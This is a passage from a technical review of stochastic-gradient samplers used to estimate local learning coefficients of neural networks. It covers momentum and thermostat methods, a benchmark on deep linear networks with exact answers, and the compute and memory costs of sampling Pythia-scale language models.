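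With much less friction than this, the chain swings back and forth and takes about 3/α steps to settle. With much more friction, it takes about 3α/(εa) steps, as many as SGLD takes with a step size of ε/α.

That equivalence also explains when gradient noise removes the gain. SGLD with a step size of ε/α would have the same excess variance, κ/α. Momentum reduces the discretization error of such a large step but doesn't reduce the gradient noise. So if gradient noise limits the step size in SGLD, it imposes the same limit on SGHMC without a noise estimate.

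Suppose the curvature ratio is 100 and gradient noise also widens the SGLD draws by 3% in the stiffest direction. At the settings where SGHMC needs 90 steps, the same noise would widen its draws by about 97%. Reducing that to 3% would take about 2,800 steps, only slightly fewer than SGLD needs. A perfect noise estimate would preserve SGHMC's full speedup, because κ is still just below α, but an estimate that is 10% off would leave the variance off by about 10%.

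In the well-specified case discussed earlier, with nβ = 72,400 and minibatches of 500, κ is 145 times the discretization bias of SGLD, so SGHMC with κ̂ = 0 offers essentially no speed-up. With nβ = 30 and minibatches of 1,024, the ratio is 0.03. Friction could then fall to about 0.03 before gradient noise caused as much bias as discretization does in SGLD, allowing a speed-up of about thirty times. Momentum is therefore most promising for chains run at a low inverse temperature.

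Chen and colleagues compared SGHMC with SGLD under conditions favourable to momentum, on a two-parameter Gaussian with correlation 0.9. Using ten million draws at each of five step sizes, they found that SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately and produced much less correlated draws. The Gaussian's curvature was 19 times greater in the stiff direction than in the flat one, and in the stiff direction the added gradient noise would bias SGLD only a tenth as much as discretization. On a real film-rating task, the two samplers had nearly identical prediction errors, 0.8411 and 0.8412.

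### The Nosé–Hoover thermostat

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, avoid estimating the noise by measuring its effect. If the sampler is running at the right temperature, the average squared momentum per parameter is ε/2. Their stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) raises the friction when the measured value is higher and lowers it when the value is lower:

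α ← α + ‖r‖²/d − ε/2

The injected noise has a fixed variance of εα₀, where α₀ is the starting friction. The friction then settles around α₀ plus the average of κ over all directions. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's printed version, the injected noise grows with the friction, which stops the adjustment from working. Their version also omits the square on ‖r‖.

Ding and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a one-parameter density with two peaks, using gradient noise of known size and no injected noise. With friction equal to the noise level, a million draws reproduced the density. With ten times that friction, the chain got stuck in one minimum, and with a tenth of it, the draws spread out like a random walk. The thermostat adjusted the friction to the right level automatically. *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems* (2015) found that SGNHT estimated the posterior mean of a logistic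 regression more accurately than SGLD with a fixed step size. A better integration scheme reached the same accuracy as a simpler one at almost four times the step size.

A single friction value can't correct noise that differs between directions, because the thermostat measures only the total kinetic energy. This is a serious problem at a degenerate minimum. Suppose α₀ is 0.01, 90% of the directions are flat and free of gradient noise, and the other 10% have κ = 0.02. The friction settles at 0.012. The variance is then 17% too small in the flat directions and 2.5 times too large in the constrained ones, so the LLC estimate is also 2.5 times too large. Without the thermostat it would be three times too large. Checking the total kinetic energy would not reveal these errors, because the total is exactly right.

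Setting α₀ = 0, which removes the injected noise, would be a bad choice in this example, although *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) calls even this value reasonable. The flat directions would have friction but no noise, so the chain would settle at the checkpoint's values along them.

Ding and colleagues derive a version with a full matrix of friction values, which needs d² extra variables, but they report that a single value works well in practice. *High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models* (2015) describes a compromise with several thermostat variables, but fewer than d². One per parameter would handle noise that differs between parameters, but not noise correlated across them. *Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling* (2015) states the guarantee for the single-variable thermostat under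 the assumption that the noise is equal in all directions.

The thermostat can also adjust too slowly. It takes about 2α/ε steps to make most of an adjustment, which is a million steps at α = 0.01 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the step size that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks. The standard form would therefore barely move during a chain of ordinary length. Ding and colleagues' theory allows the update to be multiplied by any positive constant, so users can speed it up.

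### Betancourt's objection

Some statisticians doubt that Hamiltonian dynamics should be combined with minibatch gradients. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that HMC scales to complex distributions because its long paths stay close to surfaces of constant energy. With full gradients, smaller steps keep the path as close as desired, whatever the dimension. A path computed from one subset of the data follows the energy surfaces of a different distribution, so smaller steps only make it follow the wrong surfaces more closely.

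Changing the subset at every step helps only to the extent that the average gradient of the chosen subsets matches the full gradient. Betancourt shows that using every subset equally often, in a symmetric order, removes the bias, but this takes a pass over all the data. He also tested using a single subset for each path, on a Gaussian model with 500 data points per dimension, split into batches of 20. With full gradients he could hold the acceptance rate steady as the dimension grew, but with subsets the rate collapsed.

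Friction addresses the bias part of this objection. SGHMC draws a fresh minibatch at every step, so the gradient errors over a fixed simulated time average out more as the step size ε shrinks. With the right noise estimate, or in the limit of small steps, the chain samples from its target distribution. Betancourt's claim that step size can't control the bias applies to paths that use only a few subsets of the data.

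Friction doesn't resolve the objection about efficiency. Momentum decorrelates after about 1/α steps, and gradient noise sets a lower limit on α. Betancourt says that Chen and colleagues gave up coherent exploration for a diffusive correction, and the calculation above supports this when gradient noise is large. But when κ is small, the friction can be low enough to preserve much of the coherent motion.

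His evidence about dimension matters less for LLC estimates because they need only an average loss, and an acceptance rate is a much stricter standard. The same applies to the Metropolis test for Langevin steps. The 2017 paper *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* agrees that naive subsampling compromises the features that let HMC scale, but proposes two subsampling versions of HMC itself.

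### Combining momentum with preconditioning

*Bayesian Optimization with Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Springenberg, Klein and colleagues, 2016) adds the per-parameter step sizes of RMSProp-SGLD to SGHMC. The running average of squared gradients also supplies a diagonal noise estimate, so the method doesn't need κ̂ = 0. The sampler freezes the step sizes and noise estimate after burn-in, which avoids the bias from the missing drift term. The friction is 0.05 per step, or higher if the noise estimate requires it.

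The gains from preconditioning and momentum can multiply. In the well-specified case, preconditioning reduces the curvature ratio from 10,000 to 100, and with momentum the number of steps then scales with the square root of that ratio, which is 10. This again requires gradient noise to be small and the stiff and soft directions to line up with individual parameters.

Springenberg and colleagues tested how well their adapted version of SGHMC predicts on four small regression datasets. Compared with plain SGHMC tuned separately for each dataset, it had a higher average log likelihood on three and a slightly lower one on the fourth. On the yacht dataset, plain SGHMC scored −13.6 with one shared setting and −1.8 when tuned, while the adapted version scored −1.1. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) still uses the adapted version as the main baseline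 for Bayesian neural networks and calls it widely recognized as state of the art.

Nobody appears to have published a test of it on a localized posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland call it a natural candidate for their benchmark but did not include it. LLC studies still use samplers without momentum, such as the RMSProp-SGLD in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

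## Accuracy tested on networks with known answers

Most of the bias calculations so far assume a quadratic loss. To test the samplers at the degenerate minima of larger networks, researchers need networks whose LLC they can compute without sampling, and deep linear networks are the largest available.

### Exact coefficients for deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no nonlinearities between its N weight matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its minima are still highly degenerate, because multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by the inverse doesn't change the output. If the product of the layers has low rank, many other changes also preserve the output. The loss is nonetheless a polynomial simple enough for exact results, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the network's learning coefficient.

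Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, found that the formula has a simple geometric meaning. The coefficient is half the codimension of the set of minima, which is the number of independent constraints that the parameters satisfy on the largest part of that set. When every layer is a d × d matrix and the product has rank r, this gives

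λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a correction of at most N/16

The smallest interesting case is a network that applies a 2 × 2 matrix A, then a 2 × 2 matrix B, and has to learn the zero matrix. Here d = 2, N = 2 and r = 0, so the correction vanishes and λ = 3 × 4/8 = 3/2. A non-degenerate minimum with the same number of parameters, eight, would have an LLC of 4.

Counting constraints gives the same answer. On the largest part of the set of minima, A and B both have rank one. Requiring A to have rank one is one constraint, and requiring B to map A's one-dimensional output space to zero adds two more. The answer is half the total of three constraints, or 3/2.

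The network also has other kinds of minima. Taking the loss to be the sum of the squared entries of BA, the main ones are:

| Minimum | Directions with curvature | Half that number | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both zero | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| A zero, B of rank one | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| A and B both of rank one, BA = 0 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| A zero, B invertible | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When both matrices are zero, the loss has no curvature, just as u²v² has none at the origin, but sampling should still work. At nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, the exact average over the localized posterior gives an estimate of 1.49, so in this case the localizing term and the finite temperature together lower the estimate by less than 1%.

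The same formula also applies to networks of realistic size. A 20-layer network of width 1,000 has 20 million parameters. If the product of its weight matrices has rank 250, λ is about 366,000, less than 4% of the 10 million it would be at a non-degenerate minimum.

### Which minimum the formula describes

The LLC is 2 when A is zero and B is invertible, because their product then stays zero only if all four entries of A stay zero. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, 3/2, which is the lowest LLC among the minima. A chain instead measures the local coefficient.

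Furman and Lau acknowledged this in their early test of SGLD on deep linear networks. They compared estimates at randomly chosen minima with the global value, and said they expected the local and global values to be close but didn't know whether they were. In the two-layer example, the local value can be a third higher than the global value. In a deep network with one zero layer and all the others invertible, it can be almost twice the global value, so a correct estimate at such a minimum would look like a large overestimate.

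The 2025 version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark had the same weakness. It drew random weight matrices, reduced about half the layers to random ranks, and treated Aoyagi's formula as the LLC at the resulting point. Their 2026 revision mostly uses minima where every layer has the same rank as the product of the weight matrices. These are the most degenerate minima, and minima of every other kind lie arbitrarily close to them. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi note that the LLC at a point can't be higher than its values along a sequence of points approaching it. The LLC at these minima is therefore the lowest in the network, which is the value Aoyagi's formula gives.

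The revision also tests generic minima, where the ranks of the layers vary at random. Computing the LLC at these minima requires listing every family of minima that meets at the checkpoint. A program finds the families by solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so quickly with width and depth that the test only covers networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

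### The design of the benchmark

The benchmark compares SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. Its tests at the most degenerate minima use four classes of network, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. For each class, Hitchcock and Hoogland generate 100 learning problems and run each sampler over a range of step sizes.

Hitchcock and Hoogland run one chain per network to leave computation for more architectures. Every chain starts exactly at the minimum and takes 50,000 steps, of which they discard the first 90%. The dataset has a million examples, the minibatches have 500, γ is 1 and β is 1/log n.

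To construct a maximally degenerate minimum, the program starts with diagonal matrices of ones and zeros, then multiplies every layer on both sides by random invertible matrices chosen to cancel between neighbouring layers. This leaves the LLC unchanged but changes the curvatures and makes the stiff directions mixtures of many parameters. The construction therefore doesn't favour RMSProp-SGLD, which works best when curvature lines up with individual parameters.

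Hitchcock and Hoogland judge the samplers mainly by:

- **Relative error**, (λ̂ − λ)/λ. An estimate twice the true value has a relative error of 1. They report the mean and the standard deviation over the networks in a class.
- **Failure rate**, the share of estimates that come out as NaN.
- **Order preservation rate**, the share of pairs of networks that the estimates put in the correct order. With 100 networks there are 4,950 pairs.

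Order preservation matters because many users care more about whether the LLC rose or fell during training than about its absolute value. A sampler that estimated every LLC at half its true value would have a relative error of −0.5 but still order every pair correctly.

### Results at the most degenerate minima

All five samplers reach a mean relative error near zero at some step size. The two adaptive samplers, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, are accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and they combine a small mean error with a smaller spread between networks.

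SGLD reaches zero mean error only at step sizes where a large share of its runs fail. The mean error at those step sizes is a poor guide to a single LLC estimate, because one run could easily return NaN and because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the mean. When Hitchcock and Hoogland plot mean error against spread, they include only step sizes at which fewer than 10% of the estimates failed.

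The lead of the adaptive samplers depends on the size of the network:

| Parameters | Comparison at the most degenerate minima |
|---|---|
| About 100K | Adaptive samplers seem better, but the difference is less clear |
| About 1M | Adaptive samplers clearly better |
| About 10M | Adaptive samplers clearly better |
| About 100M | Adaptive samplers still best, by a narrower margin than at 10M |

Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on problem scale. The margin was narrower at 100 million parameters, so the advantage may not keep growing with size.

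Part of the adaptive samplers' tolerance may come from the benchmark's use of the same step size ε for 100 networks. These networks differ in depth and width, and their largest curvatures can differ greatly. With SGLD, a step small enough for the network with the largest curvature may make the chains in the other networks spread out too slowly. RMSProp-SGLD rescales its steps to each network's gradients, so the same ε suits more of them. This is convenient for someone measuring many models, but plain SGLD would probably come closer to matching it if the user tuned ε separately for each network.

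The benchmark's high inverse temperature also puts SGHMC at a disadvantage, because gradient noise then removes nearly all of the speed-up from momentum in the well-specified case. SGHMC may therefore not rank below RMSProp-SGLD in large networks at a low inverse temperature, which the benchmark doesn't test.

### Getting the order right

In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers also order pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers do. They begin to order pairs well at step sizes that are still too small for accurate estimates. This may be because a chain with short steps hasn't finished spreading out, which makes its estimates too low, but often by a similar factor. This suggests that someone comparing networks can use a small step size, provided it is the same for all of them.

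The networks in a class are much easier to order by LLC than the checkpoints of one model. In the 2025 version, layer widths in the 10-million class ranged from 500 to 2,000. The formula makes the LLC (λ) roughly proportional to the square of the width, so two networks at the ends of that range have LLCs that differ by a factor of about 16 if their depths are similar and their ranks are in the same proportion to their widths. Even a crude sampler should order that pair correctly. Two neighbouring checkpoints might differ by a few percent, and a high order preservation rate on the benchmark is weak evidence that a sampler could order them correctly. The spread of the relative error is more informative for comparing checkpoints.

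### Generic minima in small networks

The test on small networks gives a different ranking. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared both kinds of minimum at the same sizes, and ran each sampler at the step size with the best average accuracy. They tuned the step size separately for each kind of minimum, but the chosen values differed only for SGHMC.

| Sampler | Generic minima | Most degenerate minima |
|---|---|---|
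| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate, with less spread | Similar accuracy, more spread |
| SGLD | About as good as SGHMC and SGNHT | Too low, with more spread |
| RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Systematically too high | At most slightly too high |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Raising the step size did not solve SGLD's problems at the most degenerate minima, because it caused numerical errors in more runs. Every sampler's estimates varied more at the most degenerate minima than at the generic ones.

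Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimate. The missing drift term is one possible cause, but it could produce a large error at these settings only if the gradient noise were much smaller than in the well-specified case. Rerunning the test with the preconditioning factors frozen after burn-in would show whether the missing term is responsible.

This result weakens the case for RMSProp-SGLD more than the large-scale results might suggest. Training doesn't necessarily lead to the most degenerate minimum, and nobody can yet compute the LLC at generic minima of large deep linear networks. The adaptive samplers could have the same upward bias at those minima, and the benchmark would not detect it.

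The good results of SGHMC and SGNHT also warrant some caution, because their updates as printed in the revision still contain the errors described in the previous section. Anyone implementing these samplers from the printed pseudocode should first check them on a quadratic loss.

### Why an abrupt failure can be useful

Above a certain step size, RMSProp-SGLD's LLC estimates suddenly jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest LLC any minimum can have (where d is the number of parameters), and its loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't make it obvious that the step is too large.

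Hitchcock and Hoogland count RMSProp-SGLD's sudden breakdown as an advantage, because someone measuring a real network has no correct answer to compare with. They can raise ε until the chain visibly fails and then choose a smaller value. AdamSGLD's estimate inflates gradually, so they could settle on a step size that is already distorting it. The delay in AdamSGLD's averaged gradient would cause this gradual inflation.

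The signal only rules out steps that are much too long. It doesn't detect a chain that is too short, or the systematic overestimates at generic minima, which occurred at the step size with the best accuracy. An estimate above d/2, half the number of sampled parameters, must still be wrong for any network, so this limit is a useful check for any sampler.

### Attention heads with no known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a small transformer language model with four attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it for 75,000 steps on a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads at checkpoints throughout training, using step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003.

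For the head they show, the second in the third layer, RMSProp-SGLD's curves agree better across step sizes than SGLD's. When the step is too large, the RMSProp-SGLD chain ends in NaN. They take these results, and the fewer spikes in RMSProp-SGLD's loss traces, as evidence that the advantages seen in deep linear networks carry over to other architectures.

The evidence concerns stability, not accuracy. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that no exact values exist for comparison when researchers estimate the learning coefficient of one part of a transformer. Comparing step sizes would expose an error that grows with ε, such as ordinary discretization bias. But the missing drift term can cause a bias that barely depends on ε, and the curves would then agree on the wrong value. The four values of ε are also not comparable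 between the two samplers.

The scale is also modest. Each head has four 256 × 32 weight matrices, so a chain updates only about 33,000 parameters while the rest of the model stays fixed. The adaptive samplers' advantage was least clear at the most degenerate minima of deep linear networks with 100,000 parameters, the class closest in size.

Another check that doesn't require knowing the true LLC uses a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the true LLC doesn't change either. Furman and Lau found that their SGLD estimates were also unchanged, given suitable preconditioning. This shows whether estimates agree across equivalent networks, but an estimator that was wrong by the same factor in all of them would still pass.

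### How far the results carry over

In deep linear networks, the learning coefficient always equals half the codimension of the set of minima, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular". For a general analytic loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound, and the coefficient can be much lower. For example, the loss u⁴ has a set of minima with codimension 1, but its coefficient is ¼ instead of ½.

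This makes the test easier in one respect. A chain that starts where A and B are both zero can drift to nearby minima where both have rank one. The loss there is quadratic in three directions and flat in the rest, so sampling it correctly gives the right answer of 3/2. The loss u⁴ has no better-behaved minimum nearby, so the sampler has to sample the quartic shape correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks may not represent every form of degeneracy, and call for a wider set of benchmarks.

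Some theoretical results could help test samplers. The 2026 algorithm for two-dimensional models computes the exact learning coefficient at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, and the paper suggests using such values to calibrate sampling estimators. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats three-layer networks with ReLU units as well as deep linear networks. For other nonlinear networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds, which can reveal that a sampler overestimates but not that it underestimates. All of these models differ greatly from a modern transformer in size or structure.

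The benchmark also checks only the average loss. At the step size that Lau and colleagues used for their largest deep linear networks, 2 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps of SGLD advance the diffusion by a time of 0.001. In a perfectly flat direction, the draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 1 for the localized posterior. The LLC estimate can still be right, because a perfectly flat direction adds nothing to the loss. But a chain that passes this way hasn't sampled the whole localized posterior, so it could misestimate other quantities that depend on how far the parameters spread, such as some of the covariances behind susceptibilities.

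The largest class of networks tested has about 100 million parameters, well below the billions in the language models that researchers now study. The trend from 10 million to 100 million parameters gives little basis for guessing which sampler would do best in models that large.

Finally, the benchmark uses models that can represent the true function perfectly and places each checkpoint exactly at a minimum of the loss. It therefore doesn't test the samplers at points where the loss still slopes, as it usually does at checkpoints from real training. Moving the checkpoint a known distance from the minimum would test this, but Aoyagi's formula would no longer give the correct answer.

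## What a checkpoint costs in forward and backward passes

Hitchcock and Hoogland could run chains of 50,000 steps because each example for a deep linear network is a single vector. Published chains for language models are usually much shorter, because each example is a string of tokens and researchers often want estimates for many components at many checkpoints.

### The accounting rule

At each step, the sampler runs one forward and one backward pass on every example in the minibatch. In the forward pass, each entry of a weight matrix takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about 4, because each layer needs two products of the same size. One gives the gradient of its weights, and the other gives the gradient of its inputs for the layer below. The total for one estimate is

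operations ≈ 6 × d × chains × (burn-in + retained steps) × m × tokens per example

Here d counts all the model's parameters, even if the sampler updates only some of them. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. For Pythia-1B, these add less than 1% to its total at 128 tokens and about 13% at 2,048.

DevInterp 2.0, the current version of Timaeus' Python library for these measurements, counts steps the same way. According to its PyPI page, a chain's length is the number of draws times the steps between draws, plus the burn-in. The page's examples use four chains of 200 draws.

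An LLC estimate reuses the losses from the gradient's forward passes, so the only extra computation is the baseline loss at w*. In short runs, the baseline can take more computation than the chains. For example, four chains of 200 steps with minibatches of 64 process 51,200 examples, and a baseline computed on a million examples would take over six times as many operations. Evaluating w* on the chain's own minibatches instead adds only a third to the computation for each step.

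### The Pythia-1B sweep

Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on every attention head, feed-forward block and layer of Pythia-1B, and on the whole model. They did this at all 154 public checkpoints, for two versions of the bracket-matching task. For each head or block, they used two chains of 160 updates, with minibatches of eight 128-token strings. That is about 330,000 tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take about 20 seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

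The chains for layers and for the whole model were slightly longer, at 180 and 210 updates. The 49,588 estimates used 16.5 billion tokens and about 10²⁰ operations, or 11 to 12 days on the same processor. Training Pythia-1B used 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Sampling and training both take about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the sweep used about 5.5% of the model's training compute.

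Chains as long as the benchmark's would require too much compute for such a sweep. With 128-token strings, 50,000 steps and minibatches of 500, a single chain would process 3.2 billion tokens and use about 1% of the training compute. Running one for each of the 49,588 estimates would take about 530 times the training compute.

These figures assume a full backward pass. If the sampler updates only one component's parameters, the program can skip the weight gradients for all other parameters and backpropagate only from the output to that component's layer. This reduces the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4 for a component in the first layer, 3 for one halfway up and little more than 2 for one in the last layer. Computing the full gradient and then masking it does not reduce the total.

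Caching the outputs of the layers below the component can save more compute. Those layers don't change during the run, so they produce the same output each time a string comes up. The sweep cycled through the same 128 strings, and storing their outputs would take only about 130 MB. For a component halfway up the network, this would reduce the total to about 2 operations per parameter per token. Ji and colleagues describe such caching for their curvature measurements, where a component in the first layer took about eleven times as much compute as one in the last.

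### Memory by sampler

The five samplers in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark all need the same forward and backward passes, but they store different numbers of parameter-sized arrays. Each needs the current parameters, their gradient, the saved checkpoint for the tether and the random noise. The table counts these four arrays plus any others the sampler carries from step to step. The last column gives the memory for a billion sampled parameters at 4 bytes each.

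| Sampler | Passes per example | Additional state | Arrays | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | 4 | 16 GB |
| RMSProp-SGLD | 1 forward, 1 backward | Average squared gradient | 5 | 20 GB |
| AdamSGLD | 1 forward, 1 backward | Average gradient and average squared gradient | 6 | 24 GB |
| SGHMC | 1 forward, 1 backward | Momentum | 5 | 20 GB |
| SGNHT | 1 forward, 1 backward | Momentum and a single friction value | 5 | 20 GB |

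The backward pass also needs memory for the network's intermediate outputs, which grows with the minibatch size but doesn't depend on the sampler. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used a minibatch of 100, the largest that fit in memory. Generating the noise for one weight matrix at a time can save nearly a whole parameter-sized array.

For a single component, the choice of sampler hardly affects memory. A head of Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters, so each additional array takes about 8 MB. Sampling all the parameters of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 110 GB with SGLD and 166 GB with AdamSGLD, more than the 80 GB on a large A100 GPU.

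Storing numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 halves the memory, but it can erase the effect of the loss. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, used this format to time their method on Pythia models, with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and nβ = 30. At those settings, a gradient of 0.01 produces a drift of less than 0.000001 per step. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so adding the drift on its own would leave a parameter of that size unchanged. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0022, would still move it. The program should add the drift and the noise together in higher precision before rounding. The noise then makes the rounding go up or down at random, which preserves the drift on average.

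### Corrections that need more passes

A Metropolis test needs the full-dataset loss for every proposal. Ji and colleagues could practically compute it because they defined the target distribution on a fixed set of 128 strings. For each component, they ran four gradient-free chains of 768 proposals. Without caching, this takes forward passes over 50 million tokens, or 10¹⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as one of their SGLD estimates. They also ran Metropolis chains guided by exact gradients, with 2,048 iterations each. On a dataset of the same size, four such chains take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 400 times as many as an SGLD estimate.

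Control variates double the computation in each step and need an initial pass over the full dataset, which all chains at a checkpoint can share. This pass adds little to long runs. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, eight chains of 4,000 steps with minibatches of 1,024 process 33 million examples, so an initial pass over one million examples would add 3%. For four chains of 200 steps with minibatches of 64, the same pass would take about twenty times as much computation as the chains. Control variates also need another parameter-sized array to store the gradient.

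In Cai's neural network experiments, the extra loss evaluations for the noise correction made each step take almost twelve times as many operations as the gradient alone. Cai evaluated the losses at every step, including burn-in, but the estimator needs them only at retained draws.

### Covariances over a probe set

Susceptibilities and influence functions take more compute than the LLC because they require the losses of particular examples at every draw. The minibatch used for the gradient is a fresh random sample that may not contain those examples, so the program has to run extra forward passes over a probe set. With P probe examples, minibatches of m examples, and k sampler steps between draws, each draw takes 6km + 2P operations per parameter per token.

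Kreer and colleagues evaluate every training example of interest and every query at each draw. In their Pythia timings, they evaluated 400 training sequences and 18 queries, compared with a minibatch of 32 for the gradient, so these evaluations accounted for about 81% of the operations. An LLC estimate from the same chains would have required less than a fifth as many operations.

They compared their method with EK-FAC, an established way of computing influence that approximates the matrix of second derivatives layer by layer. On the largest Pythia models, sampling was about a hundred times faster. EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation, which they did on a million data points, and the benchmark then involved computing relatively few influence scores. On an image classifier with two million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The timings don't show that the two methods are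 equally accurate on language models. In a retraining test on Pythia-14M, the sampled scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the actual outcomes, even after a wide search for good sampler settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC.

*Structural Inference* used four chains of 200 draws with minibatches of 64 for its ordinary susceptibilities. For susceptibilities of individual tokens, it used 100 draws and minibatches of 16, which reduces the gradient computation by a factor of eight. Each component needs its own chains, because a susceptibility describes how the loss responds when only that component's parameters vary. Covering all 144 heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B therefore takes 144 sets of chains, each with its own evaluations on the probe set.

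DevInterp 2.0 lets the user name several probe datasets and choose how many batches of each to evaluate per draw. Its PyPI example uses five batches of computer code. If these are the same size as the gradient batch and the program records a draw at every step, evaluating them raises the compute per draw from 6 units to 16. The library saves the loss of every token at every draw, so a user can compute an LLC and influence functions from one sampling run. Susceptibilities still need a separate run for each set of parameters.

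*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a far larger probe set. It used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences. The data contain 74,508 pairs of responses. The sampler used four chains of 100 draws each, with 30 steps between draws and minibatches of 16. Evaluating every pair at every draw would take about 30 million pair evaluations, or as much compute as training on the whole dataset about 130 times.

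At that scale, taking thirty steps between draws with minibatches of 16 adds only about 2% to the compute needed to evaluate all the pairs once. Taking many steps makes sense here because it gives less correlated draws for the same number of evaluations.

### Published settings side by side

The table compares the number of examples that each run processes.

| Measurement | Chains × steps | Minibatch | Examples for gradients | Extra examples evaluated |
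|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of one Pythia-1B component | 2 × 160 | 8 | 2,560 | None |
| Susceptibilities of one component, small language model | 4 × 200 | 64 | 51,200 | Depends on the probe sets |
| Influence functions, Pythia timings | 4 × 500 | 32 | 64,000 | 836,000 |
| Susceptibilities, 9-billion-parameter reward model | 4 × 3,000 | 16 | 192,000 pairs | About 30 million pairs, if every draw covers them all |
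| LLC, small language models | 20 × 200 | 100 | 400,000 | None |
| LLC, deep linear networks | 1 × 50,000 | 500 | 25 million | None |
| LLC, small linear-regression transformers | 8 × 4,000 | 1,024 | 33 million | None |

The largest models have some of the smallest gradient budgets, even though an estimate at fixed settings takes the same share of training compute for any model trained on the same number of tokens. The share is the same because the number of parameters cancels in the ratio of sampling compute to training compute. But larger models have more components to measure, and they may need longer chains.

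Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,056 heads and feed-forward blocks, compared with 144 in Pythia-1B. Repeating the Pythia-1B sweep on the larger model with the same settings would take about 37% of the larger model's training compute.

These figures exclude the search for usable settings. Kreer and colleagues warn that this search can take more time than the measurement, and one of their sweeps covered 40 combinations of burn-in, inverse temperature and tether strength. To save computation, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* tuned on a few training runs and checkpoints, with chains of 1,500 steps instead of 4,000. However, settings tuned at one stage of training may be unstable or too slow at another.

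The data weights that Wang and colleagues computed from the nine-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, without new chains. They helped less in a model with a different architecture. Reusing the weights works when the goal is a better training set, but measuring the larger model's LLC still requires sampling it.

### Ways to save, and their risks

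Parallel chains finish sooner but don't reduce the number of operations, and each one has to repeat the burn-in. For the linear-regression transformers, the eight chains discarded 20,000 of their 32,000 steps as burn-in. A single chain with one 2,500-step burn-in and the same 12,000 retained steps would need only 14,500 steps, but it would take more than three times as long as eight chains running in parallel.

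Skipping the burn-in removes this waste but lowers the LLC estimate. In a direction of a quadratic loss with εa = 0.01, a single chain of 4,000 steps that starts at the minimum and keeps every draw gives 97.5% of the correct contribution to the LLC. Twenty chains of 200 steps, the same total number of steps, give 57%. The twenty chains would also give similar estimates, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

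When comparing checkpoints, reusing random numbers reduces noise with less compute. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used the same minibatches and the same injected noise for the chains at every checkpoint. Much of the random error then cancels in the differences between checkpoints, so fewer chains may be enough. For additional runs of a two-layer model, using fewer chains reduced the compute to about two TPU hours per training run. However, an unlucky set of minibatches can shift the whole curve, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that its level is right.

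Measuring fewer checkpoints reduces compute proportionally, but it can miss short-lived changes. Ji and colleagues measured all 154 checkpoints on synthetic brackets, but only 12 on brackets in natural text. The summed curvature of Pythia-1B's first-layer heads, for example, was lowest at step 6,000, and measuring every 10,000 steps would have missed that minimum.

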